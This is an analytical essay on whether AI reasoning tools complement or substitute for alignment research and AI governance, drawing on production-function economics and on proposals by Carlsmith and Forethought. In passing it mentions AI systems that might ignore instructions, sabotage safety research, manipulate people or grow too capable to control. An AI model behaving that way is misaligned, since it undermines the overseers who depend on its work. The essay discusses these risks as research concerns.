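# Epistemic AI as an input to alignment research and AI governance

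## Reasoning tools, alignment research and AI governance

Someone who wants to use a career or a grant to reduce the risks of advanced AI has to choose what to work on or fund. One option is alignment research, such as an experiment on why an AI system ignores its developers' instructions. Another is AI governance, such as drafting rules for the companies that build these systems. A third is epistemic AI ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"), which consists of AI tools that help people reason better. These tools could help both alignment researchers and policy teams, for example by finding the papers they need or estimating how likely a proposed rule is to work.

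The people, money, computing power and attention available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI are limited. An engineer who spends a year on a forecasting tool does not spend that year on alignment experiments, though the tool may speed up other people's experiments. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends a great deal on what people in alignment research and AI governance do each day and how much of that work a reasoning tool could help with.

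### What the two fields produce

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Its products include training methods that make a model less likely to deceive its users and tests that detect deception.

Much of this work is experimental, and the interviews in *What is it like doing AI safety work* show how some researchers spend their time. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, and his colleagues tried to keep the other two days free of them. He began the day by reading messages about how projects were going, and commented where he had a useful idea. On meeting days he usually joined one or two discussions, which might cover which experiments to run next. Another interviewee estimated that a day of empirical work included about six hours of coding, one of reading and one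 or two of conversation.

A researcher with an academic adviser described the longer cycle, also in *What is it like doing AI safety work*. He turns an idea into code, runs it on a GPU cluster, looks at the results and picks the next run. Once a week, he and his adviser discuss which directions to keep. After one to six months, he either has something that works or changes direction.

Apart from coding, most of a researcher's work consists of *finding* what others already know (through reading and messages), *checking* whether a result means what it seems to mean, *predicting* what an experiment will show, and *deciding* what to do next. Predicting is easy to overlook because it is part of deciding. In MAIA's *Week 8*, the closing session of an AI safety course at MIT, students learn to prioritise experiments by how much information they will gain. An experiment whose result everyone can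 guess beforehand provides very little information, so ranking experiments this way involves forecasting their results, even if nobody writes the forecasts down.

The interviews are some years old, and AI systems have probably taken over much of the coding since then. If so, finding, checking, predicting and deciding now make up a larger share of the work left for people.

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the research behind them. Brundage's *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* describes AI policy roughly as the theory and practice of authoritative decision-making about AI, and says the work varies a lot even within a single team. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists research questions such as which policies are politically and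 technically achievable, what coalition could pass them, how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and how those capabilities will develop.

One person who answered Luise's question on the Effective Altruism Forum is in governance and studies how rules would work for the people they affect. Their off-the-cuff estimate is that they spend 30% of their time reading draft or upcoming rules, 50% talking with users or drawing on personal experience to spot problems, and 20% writing up the results for legislators or the organisations concerned. Over a five-day week, that is a day and a half of *finding*, two and a half days of *checking* the draft against how people really behave and *predicting* where it will fail, and a day of writing, which includes *deciding* which problems to raise. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, Justin Shovelain, who runs the AI strategy organisation Convergence,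 says a normal week includes a day of reading and another of emails, grants and paperwork.

The forum post *What's the best way to get a sense of the day-to-day* gives a reason to temper high hopes for any one tool. It breaks down how one researcher spent their time during a single stage of a project. Talking to people, including preparation, took 30% of the time, and "being confused, reshaping the question often" took another 20%. Looking for relevant readings took 10%, so even a perfect literature search would have saved the researcher at most a tenth of the stage.

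Governance also involves bargaining. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, the ability to carry out good ideas is often scarcer than the ideas themselves. Carrying them out means settling the details, handling the politics between agencies and writing rules that survive scrutiny. Better information can help negotiators, but they still have to persuade other agencies.

### What counts as epistemic AI

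Epistemic AI means AI tools that help people or institutions form accurate beliefs and sound judgments. Most of the tools people have built or proposed fall into four kinds.

A *research assistant*, such as Elicit, finds and summarises evidence. Ought, a research lab that set out to scale up good reasoning, launched Elicit and later spun it out as a public benefit corporation (Qureshi, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*).

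A *forecaster* estimates the probability of a future event. *Design sketches* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a forecaster that people use like a search engine. A user types in a question and gets an estimate as good as one from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction. Forecasters have a great advantage over most reasoning tools because people can eventually check their estimates against what happened. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) describes the basic test. The experimenter takes a language model whose training data stop at a known date, asks it about later events whose outcomes are now known, and scores the answers. The experimenter can then change the method and run the test again, which is hard to do with human forecasters because they cannot forget what they have read.

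A *fact-checker* judges claims that people have already made. Examples in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) include notes that add context to misleading content wherever it appears, flags on sentences that misrepresent the work they cite, a running record of how reliable a speaker has been, and a way to trace a figure to its source.

A *strategic adviser* works out what would probably follow from each option in a decision. It might be a program that prepares a briefing for an official, or a whole institution. Forethought suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use the most advanced AI to advise on policy, modeled on the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress a source of information outside the executive branch. Advice is much harder to score than a forecast, since nobody can observe what would have happened under the option the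 official turned down.

These kinds overlap in practice, since a good adviser needs to be able to forecast. Qureshi distinguishes them from coordination tools, which help groups with competing interests reach and monitor agreements. An automated negotiator may rely on good forecasts, but it is a coordination tool because it is used to produce a deal.

Epistemic AI also differs from general AI progress. A more capable model will usually be better at all four jobs, but also at designing weapons or the next model. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes "understanding", with forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as the central examples, from "building", with coding, AI development, biological research and robotics. The essay gives several reasons why the two might call for different methods. People who build things usually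 get quicker and clearer feedback, can use precise mathematical models more often, and can work on one specialised part at a time, while people who try to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. The essay notes exceptions to all of these, and suggests only tentatively that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building. The distinction looks blurry in places. Coding counts as building, for example, but a good forecaster needs to be able to write code to analyse data.

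Epistemic AI is not alignment research. A fact-checker that lets a minister recognise a false claim about energy prices does not help make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

Sources differ on whether an AI agent that does alignment research counts as epistemic AI. Such an automated alignment researcher proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) classifies this sort of automation as a "risk-targeted" application, alongside screening for dangerous pathogens and separate from epistemic applications. Qureshi likewise separates tools for aligning AI models from aids to decision-making in general. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), however, defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human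 input and that actively shapes the information environment around it. Its examples include forecasters and AI scientists that design and run their own experiments, so an automated alignment researcher would qualify.

The claim that epistemic AI can speed up alignment research is almost true by definition if the term includes agents that do the research themselves. If it covers only assistants that make human researchers faster or more accurate, the claim needs separate evidence. Good results for an assistant would not show that an agent can work alone, and an agent's success would not show that assistants help researchers.

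### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones are in use before the dangers they protect against. People can try to do this by speeding up the protective technology, slowing down the dangerous one, or both.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that no ban on a commercially valuable technology can be completely effective, but that people have some power over the rate and order of development. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He also thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was worth having early despite its dangers, partly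 because it "could advise us on policy". Supporters of epistemic AI now want AI that gives good advice to arrive before AI with more dangerous capabilities.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, cite low-emission technologies as a precedent and name two conditions for the strategy to be practical. Someone must be able to anticipate what a technology will do, which is a forecasting task, and someone must be able to change when it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one lens among others, not a replacement for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea and keeps both conditions.

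Supporters of reasoning tools mostly focus on speeding up the development of useful tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, give a practical reason for this: a person can just build a useful tool, while slowing a technology down requires agreement from people who profit from it. They accept that some tools might also speed up AI progress in general, which they would count as a drawback. How much time a deliberate effort can gain is uncertain. Forethought thinks it may be only weeks or a few months for products already in demand, and many months or even years for neglected ones. A technology can be possible well before people can use it. Qureshi points out that scientists had proven the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines based on it came only in late 2020.

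### Three answers

People who accept these definitions can still disagree widely about how much effort the tools deserve. Forethought suggests that around 30% of the people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should already be focusing on helpful AI applications, which include coordination tools and automated safety research as well as epistemic AI. Qureshi would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on tools for reasoning and coordination, but warns that many could do more good elsewhere.

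Behind such numbers lie different answers to the question of how reasoning tools relate to the other two fields:

- Reasoning tools are an input, which alignment researchers and policy teams use to produce more work or better work.
- Reasoning tools are a rival, which draws on the same limited people, money and computing power.
- Reasoning tools are a possible replacement, which could in time do much of the research and policy analysis that people do now.

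The answers are compatible, since a project to build a tool can compete for grants this year and still make experiments cheaper next year.

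## What it means to be a substitute, a complement or an input

The everyday words "input", "rival" and "replacement" overlap, but economists have more precise terms. An *input* is anything people use to produce something else, and its value is what it adds to the product. Land, tractors and labor are inputs to growing wheat.

Let S be the safety achieved, A the amount of alignment or governance work, and E the amount of epistemic tools. A and E are both measured in money, so a unit of each costs the same. The *marginal product* of A is the increase in S from a little more A while E stays the same. A and E are *complements* if more E raises the marginal product of A, and *substitutes* if more E lowers it.

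The marginal product of A is the derivative ∂S/∂A. The cross-partial derivative ∂²S/∂A∂E measures how that marginal product changes as E grows. A and E are complements if it is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The relationship is symmetric, so if tools make research more valuable, research also makes tools more valuable.

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, trace this test to the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth, who applied it to the goods a consumer buys. In an example quoted in *Refuting Samuelson's Capitulation on the Re-switching of Techniques* (2019), Paul Samuelson calls coffee and tea substitutes because people drink one or the other, and tea and lemon complements because people want them together. Complementarity is a good example of Samuelson's warning that the simplest things are often the hardest to understand fully.

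### Three ways tools could add to safety

Suppose first that S = A^0.8 × E^0.2, where S is safety, A is alignment research and E is epistemic AI tools. The marginal product of A is then 0.8 × (E/A)^0.2, which rises with E, so the cross-partial is positive. Doubling the tools makes the next unit of research about 15% more productive. If safety works like this, a better AI forecaster and additional researchers increase each other's value. But the function makes S zero when E is zero, and people did alignment research before they had any AI tools, so it is a reasonable sketch only for a field that already uses some.

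Now suppose that S = A + kE, where k is the safety that a unit of tools produces compared with a unit of research. The marginal product of A is 1 however many tools there are, so the cross-partial is zero. The textbook *Agricultural Production Economics* calls this technical independence. For example, a fact-checker might calm a public dispute about AI while a laboratory finds a better training method, and neither makes the other more or less useful. A funder should then put everything into tools if k is above 1, and into research if it is below.

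Finally, suppose that S = (A + E)^0.5. Tools and research are interchangeable here, and each additional unit of either adds less safety than the last. With 64 units of research and no tools, a little more research adds safety at a rate of 0.0625 per unit. Adding 36 units of tools lowers that rate by a fifth, to 0.05, so the cross-partial is negative. This could happen if human analysts and an automated adviser both looked for loopholes in the same draft law, since each loophole the adviser found would leave one fewer for the analysts.

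### How easily one can take the other's place

Economists also use the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. A funder might, for example, cut research slightly and add tools to keep safety at the same level. In the first case, with 80 units of research and 20 of tools, replacing each lost unit of research takes about one unit of tools. At 50 units of each, it takes about four. Both the ratio of tools to research and the amount of tools needed to replace a unit of research have quadrupled. The elasticity is the proportional change in the ratio divided by the proportional change in the replacement amount, so here it is 1.

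If one input can always replace the other at the same rate, the elasticity of substitution is infinite, and economists call the inputs perfect substitutes. The elasticity is zero if the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like a lock and its key.

Two inputs can be perfect substitutes by their elasticity of substitution without being substitutes by the effect of one on the other's marginal product. Suppose output is either A + kE or (A + E)^0.5, where A is research and E is tools. The elasticity is infinite in both cases, because the same quantity of tools can always replace a unit of research. But more tools leave the marginal product of research unchanged under A + kE and reduce it under (A + E)^0.5.

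HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* gives a formula that helps to explain why. It applies under constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles the output:

elasticity = (marginal product of A × marginal product of E) ÷ (S × cross-partial)

If both inputs are useful, every term on the right except the cross-partial must be positive. The elasticity cannot be negative, so the cross-partial cannot be negative either. Under constant returns, then, two inputs can be very easy to swap and still raise each other's marginal product. Tools can make research less valuable only if the returns to the whole effort fall as it grows, as they do in the third case, where quadrupling both inputs only doubles S.

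More generally, when any mix of A and E with constant returns and an elasticity of substitution σ is raised to a power λ to represent falling returns, A and E are complements if 1/σ is greater than 1 − λ and substitutes if it is smaller. So tools that could easily stand in for researchers may still make researchers more valuable, provided there is plenty of useful work left.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI and labor across a whole economy, finds a similar threshold. When the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is 2, more AI still raises the marginal product of labor, unless physical capital substitutes too poorly for the combination of the two (an elasticity below about 0.67).

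*Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (Stern, 2008) sorts ten elasticities and concludes that there is "no one true elasticity of substitution". Under another family of definitions, based on prices, two inputs are substitutes if people use more of one when the other becomes more expensive. By that test even the inputs in A^0.8 × E^0.2 are substitutes, because a funder who wanted the same S after tools rose in price would buy more research. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a tool and still disagree on whether it is a "substitute". The marginal-product test is the relevant one for someone asking whether better tools make a career in alignment research more or less worthwhile.

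### Why the sign is hard to measure

Even where there are data, whether two inputs are substitutes or complements can depend on what the analyst counts as a unit of input. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labor at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. They call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

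Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which means that the two are easy to swap. They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments had become more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations and assumed that the ratio of research to training compute was the same at every company in every year.

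Epistemic tools are probably harder to count than computing power. A unit of E could be a subscription, an hour of use or a forecast that someone acted on.

The scale used to measure safety also matters. *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable* (Chambers and Echenique, 2006) explains that rescaling the outcome can change the sign of a cross-partial, even if the new scale ranks every outcome in the same order. Among the three functions above, squaring (A + E)^0.5 gives A + E, which turns the substitutes into independent inputs. Taking the logarithm of A^0.8 × E^0.2 makes the complements independent too. Calling A and E complements therefore means little unless S has a meaningful unit, such as percentage-point reductions in the probability of a catastrophe.

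However, rescaling the measure of safety does not change the best way to divide a budget, because the division that gives the most safety on one scale also gives the most on any other scale that ranks outcomes in the same order.

### Complements still compete for money

Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between A and E, and safety follows the first function, A^0.8 × E^0.2. The marginal product of E is then A/(4E) times that of A. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of actual spending.

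| Research and governance (A) | Tools (E) | Safety (S) | Yield of a little more E, relative to a little more A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 45.0 | 12.25 |
| 90 | 10 | 58.0 | 2.25 |
| 80 | 20 | 60.6 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 55.3 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 80 | 26.4 | 0.06 |

At 98/2, the next small sum yields 12.25 times as much in tools as in research. At 80/20 the two yields are equal and no transfer can improve on the split. Past that point tools yield less than research, and at 60/40 they yield less than two fifths as much. A and E are complements in every row, but funding more tools is good advice in the first row and not in the last, so complementarity alone is not enough to justify it.

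The table also shows that avoiding an extreme split matters more than getting the split exactly right. Moving from 98/2 to 90/10 achieves more than four fifths of the available gain.

Stronger complementarity does not necessarily justify a larger share for tools. If safety needed exactly one unit of tools for every four of research, the best split would again be 80/20, but tools beyond the twentieth unit would add nothing.

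The 80/20 split comes from the exponents. In the first function, 1% more A raises S by about 0.8%, and 1% more E raises it by about 0.2%. More generally, if returns to scale are constant and a company minimises its costs, the share of spending that goes to each input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to study research at AI companies.

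If a field spends 2% on tools, it doesn't follow that tools deserve 2%. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company is not minimising its costs, its spending reflects what it *believes* about marginal products. The same is true of people who fund safety work, and they have no profits to check those beliefs against. Forethought's suggested 30% share for helpful AI applications can be read as a guess at an exponent.

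### Four claims about one tool

Arguments about epistemic AI often run together four claims:

- The tool replaces some of a researcher's hours.
- The tool replaces what the field produces.
- The tool draws on the same budget as the field.
- People in the field use the tool in their work.

Saving researchers' time often has the opposite effect from the one people fear when they call a tool a substitute for alignment research. A researcher who spends less time searching for papers can run more experiments, so a year of their work is worth more. The same tool can replace some work and make other work more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models AI that does the same work as one group of workers. As the AI becomes more productive, the wages of a second group, whose labor complements it, rise relative to those of the first.

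Future AI tools may also substitute for work the field does today. Forethought expects AI to make some current safety work obsolete before long, and suggests postponing tasks that can realistically wait until AI can do them with little effort. In that case, tools that arrive in a few years would lower the value of work done now, even if they raise the value of work done alongside them.

Whether an epistemic AI tool competes with alignment research for funding depends on who pays for the tool. One that covers its costs with revenue from commercial customers may take very little money from safety funders, but it can still hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on alignment.

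Here is how the claims apply to three tools.

| Tool | Replaces hours? | Replaces the field's output? | Same budget? | Used in the field's work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature tool for alignment researchers | Yes | No | If safety funders pay for it | Yes |
| Public fact-checker | Rarely | In part | If safety funders pay for it | Rarely |
| Forecast that prompts a law | Sometimes | In part | If safety funders pay for it | Usually |

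A literature search tool is the easiest case to classify. Researchers use it in their work and it saves them hours, but the list of papers it produces is not itself an alignment result. The tool is probably a complement to alignment research, because it leaves researchers more time for the parts that only they can do.

A public fact-checker can complement governance work without being an input to anyone's research. If it helps voters recognise false claims about an AI bill, a well-drafted bill may be more likely to pass, which raises the value of drafting it well. But if a governance organisation spends much of its time correcting false claims, the fact-checker does part of its job, and an extra member of staff adds less than before. Whether the fact-checker is a complement or a substitute may therefore differ between organisations.

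It is hard to divide the credit for a law that a forecast helped bring about. Suppose a forecaster estimates that AI systems will probably gain some dangerous ability within two years, and legislators respond by requiring tests for it. The forecast may have replaced a report that policy analysts would have written making the same point, but it did not replace the drafting or the bargaining. If the law needed both a timely warning and a finished draft, it would not have passed if either had been missing. The forecaster's supporters and the drafters' supporters can therefore each fairly claim the law's full benefit, but adding their claims together would count that benefit twice.

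Forecasts are already an input to safety work. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, calls the future capability of AI systems one input to its risk assessments (METR (2026)). Economists and METR's own researchers built the forecasting models in that example, and it still has to be shown that an AI forecaster can supply better or cheaper forecasts.

### What evidence has to show

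The first question is whether anyone uses the tool. Even an accurate forecaster has a marginal product of zero if no one consults it, and close to zero if officials consult it only to support decisions they have already made. Counts of registered users are weak evidence of a tool's influence. It is more useful to know which tasks people use it for and whether they act differently afterwards.

A tool that saves hours raises output, meaning sound experimental results or better rules, only if people use those hours to do more or better work. The tasks it cannot help with limit the total gain. Workers' own estimates of the gain are weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues say that self-reported productivity gains from AI are hard to interpret, and would like to see a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the more capable system.

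A trial of that kind can show that a tool helps, but showing that it complements research takes a further comparison. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple one for labor and computing power at AI companies: ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The same questions work for tools. Under the first function, doubling research raises S by 74%, doubling tools raises it by 15%, and doubling both raises it by 100%, which is more than the two separate gains combined. Under A + kE, the gain from doubling both exactly equals the sum of the separate gains. Under (A + E)^0.5, starting from 80 and 20, the separate gains are 34% and 10%, and doubling both gives 41%, which is less than their sum. Managers' answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the right quantity, which is how the joint gain compares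 with the separate ones.

The last question is whether the team would have produced the output anyway. This depends partly on whether the tool would have arrived soon regardless, and Forethought accepts that companies may build it without any special effort. If an assistant raises a team's output by 10%, and its builders make it available six months earlier than it would otherwise have been, they add about 5% of a year's output, which they have to weigh against the cost of building it.

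It is also hard to tell whether a forecast changed the result. Legislators who passed a law after reading a forecast might have passed the same law a month later without the forecast, and no one can rerun the year to check. A partial remedy is to ask officials to write down their plans before they see the forecast, then compare those plans with what they do afterwards.

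## Proposals to spend AI labor on AI safety

Some writers consider how to use the total supply of AI labor, rather than single tools such as forecasters or literature tools, which usually help one team with one job. AI labor here means the cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people or alongside them. As it becomes cheap and plentiful, companies and governments will have to decide how much of it to spend on safety and which tasks to do first. Reasoning and advice appear on most of these writers' lists of tasks, but at very different ranks.

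### Carlsmith's security factors

The most detailed of these lists is part of a series of essays by a philosopher who now works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, begins with a deliberately simple model that measures the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its *safety range* reaches up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" determine whether that happens:

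- *Safety progress* extends the safety range, for example through better ways to shape a model's motives or to limit what it could do if it went rogue.
- *Risk evaluation* tracks the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step in development would put them. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.
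- *Capability restraint* steers or pauses development so that the frontier stays inside the range. It includes caution by a single company, agreements between companies, and enforcement by governments.

Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave partly covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the slime is gone. A brighter flashlight helps the explorers see where to point the lamp and when to stop, but it doesn't melt the slime, and it is of little use if they would walk on regardless. The three factors therefore look like complements in the economists' sense, since more of one raises the value of the others.

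### Where reasoning tools fit

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith lists ways for AI labor to strengthen each factor. He is interested in strategies that rely on future AI labor but don't first require human researchers to make a radical breakthrough in alignment.

Most of the epistemic uses fall under risk evaluation. AI systems could design and run tests, help write and assess safety cases, and build models with deliberate flaws for researchers to study. Carlsmith singles out forecasting because it gives concrete, numerical feedback, which developers can use to train a forecaster and to judge how good it is. He adds that AI can improve society's reasoning in general, which helps to the extent that it informs judgments about AI risk.

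Carlsmith places advice under capability restraint. A company that understands what a new model is likely to do may decide to wait, and a good adviser could help its leaders choose more wisely by their own standards. Carlsmith also lists AI negotiators and help with designing export controls, drafting domestic regulation, and explaining the risks to the public. Safety progress also includes one epistemic use: detecting and blocking attempts by AI systems to manipulate people.

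An example in Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* helps show how an estimate of risk could lead to restraint. Two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50% if only one rushes and 10% if neither does. Suppose, for illustration, that the first country's leaders value extinction at 0, a world order that they lead at 100, and a shared order at 80. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to them on average and holding back is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so they do better by holding back, even without a treaty.

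Now suppose the leaders wrongly believe that rushing carries only a 10% risk. They expect 0.9 × 100 = 90 from rushing, so they rush. A trusted and accurate forecast would change their decision. Carlsmith argues more generally that an actor who does not believe in the risk may rush whatever anyone else does.

Better forecasts can correct mistaken beliefs that lead to a race, but some races would continue without any mistake. In the same example, Carlsmith puts the chance of extinction at 60% if the rival is already rushing and would get there first, so even leaders with perfectly accurate beliefs would have a strong reason to rush too. Stopping such a race requires an agreement that both sides can verify.

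### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

In Carlsmith's proposal, the work is urgent because the *AI safety feedback loop* has to outpace the *AI capabilities feedback loop* or restrain it. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI systems do more of the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, developers use systems they can already use safely to strengthen the security factors. This gives them safe access to more capable systems, which can strengthen the factors further.

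AI labor could be dangerous if it speeds up only the capabilities loop. If it made capabilities research ten times faster and left alignment research at its old pace, a year's worth of capabilities progress would arrive in about five weeks, alongside only five weeks' worth of alignment progress. Carlsmith thinks AI systems would then soon be too capable to control, unless someone slowed development a great deal. Automated alignment research mainly helps the safety loop keep up, while forecasting and advice mainly help people hold the capabilities loop back.

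Some people reject this approach because they expect AI labor to remain unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, want a long global pause during which scientists find ways to enhance human intelligence and the enhanced humans then work on alignment. Carlsmith replies that long pauses are very hard to achieve, and that it would be foolish to give up such a powerful source of help on the present evidence.

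He hopes that developers can use a *sweet spot*, a range of capability in which AI systems are good enough to improve the security factors radically, but human precautions still prevent them from disempowering humanity. If society can slow down only for a limited time, the sweet spot may be the best time to do it, because AI systems could contribute less to safety work during an earlier pause and could already take over by the time of a later one.

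Carlsmith notes that each factor could have its own sweet spot, and that AI may be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research. AI may also be able to help with forecasting and advice that early. If so, epistemic AI could matter most before automated alignment research works well, when people are deciding whether and when to slow down.

However, the abilities that make AI useful for safety could be the same ones that make it dangerous. Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous, progress could be so fast that this period lasts only a few months. Carlsmith also worries about plans to race now and slow down later. Slowing down early might make it easier to slow down again, because governments and companies would have practised working together and built some of the necessary institutions.

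### What Carlsmith puts first

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI labor for safety. He devotes an essay to its problems (*Can we safely automate alignment research?*), and in his later essay on restraint he still calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow". But he adds that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, how much time they have matters. Forecasts and advice that persuaded a company to wait six months would give its automated researchers six more months to work, so automation could make good advice more valuable.

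Carlsmith gives general improvements in reasoning much lower priority. He uses the term *backdrop capacity* for how well a civilization functions overall, including its wealth, health, institutions, public debate, forecasting, scientific understanding and wisdom. He expects AI to improve much of this if there is time before superintelligence, and thinks the improvement could make an important difference. But he doubts that people working on safety should actively focus on backdrop capacity, because it affects the risk of losing control of AI more diffusely than the security factors do.

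This ranking applies to uses more than to tools. The same forecaster contributes to risk evaluation when a safety team asks it whether the next model will be able to break into banks, and to backdrop capacity when a voter asks it about inflation. Carlsmith's doubts therefore count against funding a better-informed public as a safety project, but not against building a forecaster for the people who approve new models.

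A commenter on Carlsmith's essay made a similar point about advice, agreeing that civilization's wisdom is a diffuse target but suggesting the use of AI advisers to make *specific actors* wiser. People can make up for some of an adviser's weaknesses, so advisers might also be useful at a lower level of capability than fully independent AI researchers. Focusing on specific actors seems a good answer to the objection that the target is diffuse, provided that those actors want the advice. An adviser to the leaders of a few AI companies could influence important decisions directly, but those leaders also have strong commercial reasons to ignore it.

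### Do the categories describe the problem?

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that its categories mostly reflect what people say about using AI for safety, rather than the problem itself. His clearest example was the section on the main objections to AI for AI safety (that people could not evaluate the work, that AI systems would sabotage it, and that systems able to help would be dangerous). Wentworth wanted a list of the ways the strategy might actually fail, which could be quite different from a list of common objections.

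Carlsmith agreed that the essay risked being "too anchored on the existing discourse" and that failure modes are generally a better framing. But he asked which important considerations the section had left out. On this point, Wentworth had criticized the framing but had not named a failure mode that the section had missed.

Wentworth criticized the security factors on the grounds that each developer has its own capability frontier and safety range, and human survival depends on all of them. He added that the frontier and the range affect each other, so it is not obvious that they should be separate categories. On risk evaluation, he asked who does the analysis, how it reaches decision-makers, and why they would act on it. He still thought it reasonable to separate risk evaluation from the other two factors, because people commonly distinguish between finding out what is true and acting on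 it.

Carlsmith replied that he had discussed several of these complications in the previous essay and had deliberately chosen a simpler model. He thought specifying who evaluates the risk, and how, would add too much detail. That is reasonable for a general model, but a funder needs those details, because the three factors alone don't distinguish a forecast that changes a decision from one that nobody reads.

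### Forethought's three clusters

Carlsmith describes the perspective of Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt as quite similar to his own. Their proposal, *AI Tools for Existential Security*, nevertheless gives epistemic AI a more prominent place. Forethought sorts the most promising applications into three clusters and matches each one to a step in dealing with a risk:

- *Epistemic applications* help people identify challenges and find strategies for meeting them. The examples are forecasting, fact-checking and AI for philosophy, which might help humanity avoid a catastrophic moral mistake.
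- *Coordination-enabling applications* help people agree on a strategy. They include automated negotiation, checks on whether countries are keeping to a treaty, and monitoring that can detect weapons-building without exposing everyone's private data.
- *Risk-targeted applications* help people carry the strategy out. They include automated safety research, stronger information security, and systems that screen for dangerous pathogens.

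Automated alignment research is in the third cluster. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could be decisive, because it might turn an impossible task into one that only needs enough computing power. But they describe all three clusters as especially promising and do not rank them.

Part of the difference from Carlsmith is scope. He asks about loss of control over AI, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider existential risks in general, including engineered pandemics. A forecaster may help with several of those risks, but alignment research mostly helps with one.

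Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt guess that some applications with only indirect benefits deserve lower priority. Better crops, for example, might reduce hunger, which might prevent a war, which might prevent a larger catastrophe. Both proposals therefore favor applications that improve safety in few steps, but they differ on whether public fact-checking qualifies.

The risks of coordination tools are also a reason to want epistemic tools early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small group hold on to power, or help humanity commit itself permanently to a choice before it is wise enough to choose well. A society that gets powerful tools for making binding agreements before good tools for judging them could make a very long-lasting mistake.

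### Four ways to speed an application up

Forethought describes four ways to make a chosen application arrive sooner:

- *Improve the data and the grading.* People who want an AI adviser that prevents bad decisions could collect examples of known errors, and those who want to automate a field of research could save working notes and conversations, which published papers leave out. A good benchmark gives developers a target and lets models learn from automatic scores.
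- *Build on top of existing models.* Developers can give a model extra training for a task, or write software (often called scaffolding) that breaks the task into steps and connects the model to useful tools. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period.
- *Influence who gets computing power.* As AI systems do more of the research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power companies and governments assign to it.
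- *Remove obstacles outside the AI.* An application may need a better interface, stronger privacy protection, a trusted brand, or an institution that is ready to use it.

The best method depends on the obstacle. For example, if a ministry has an accurate forecasting tool but its rules forbid officials from entering confidential information, a secure version of the tool might help, but a better benchmark will not.

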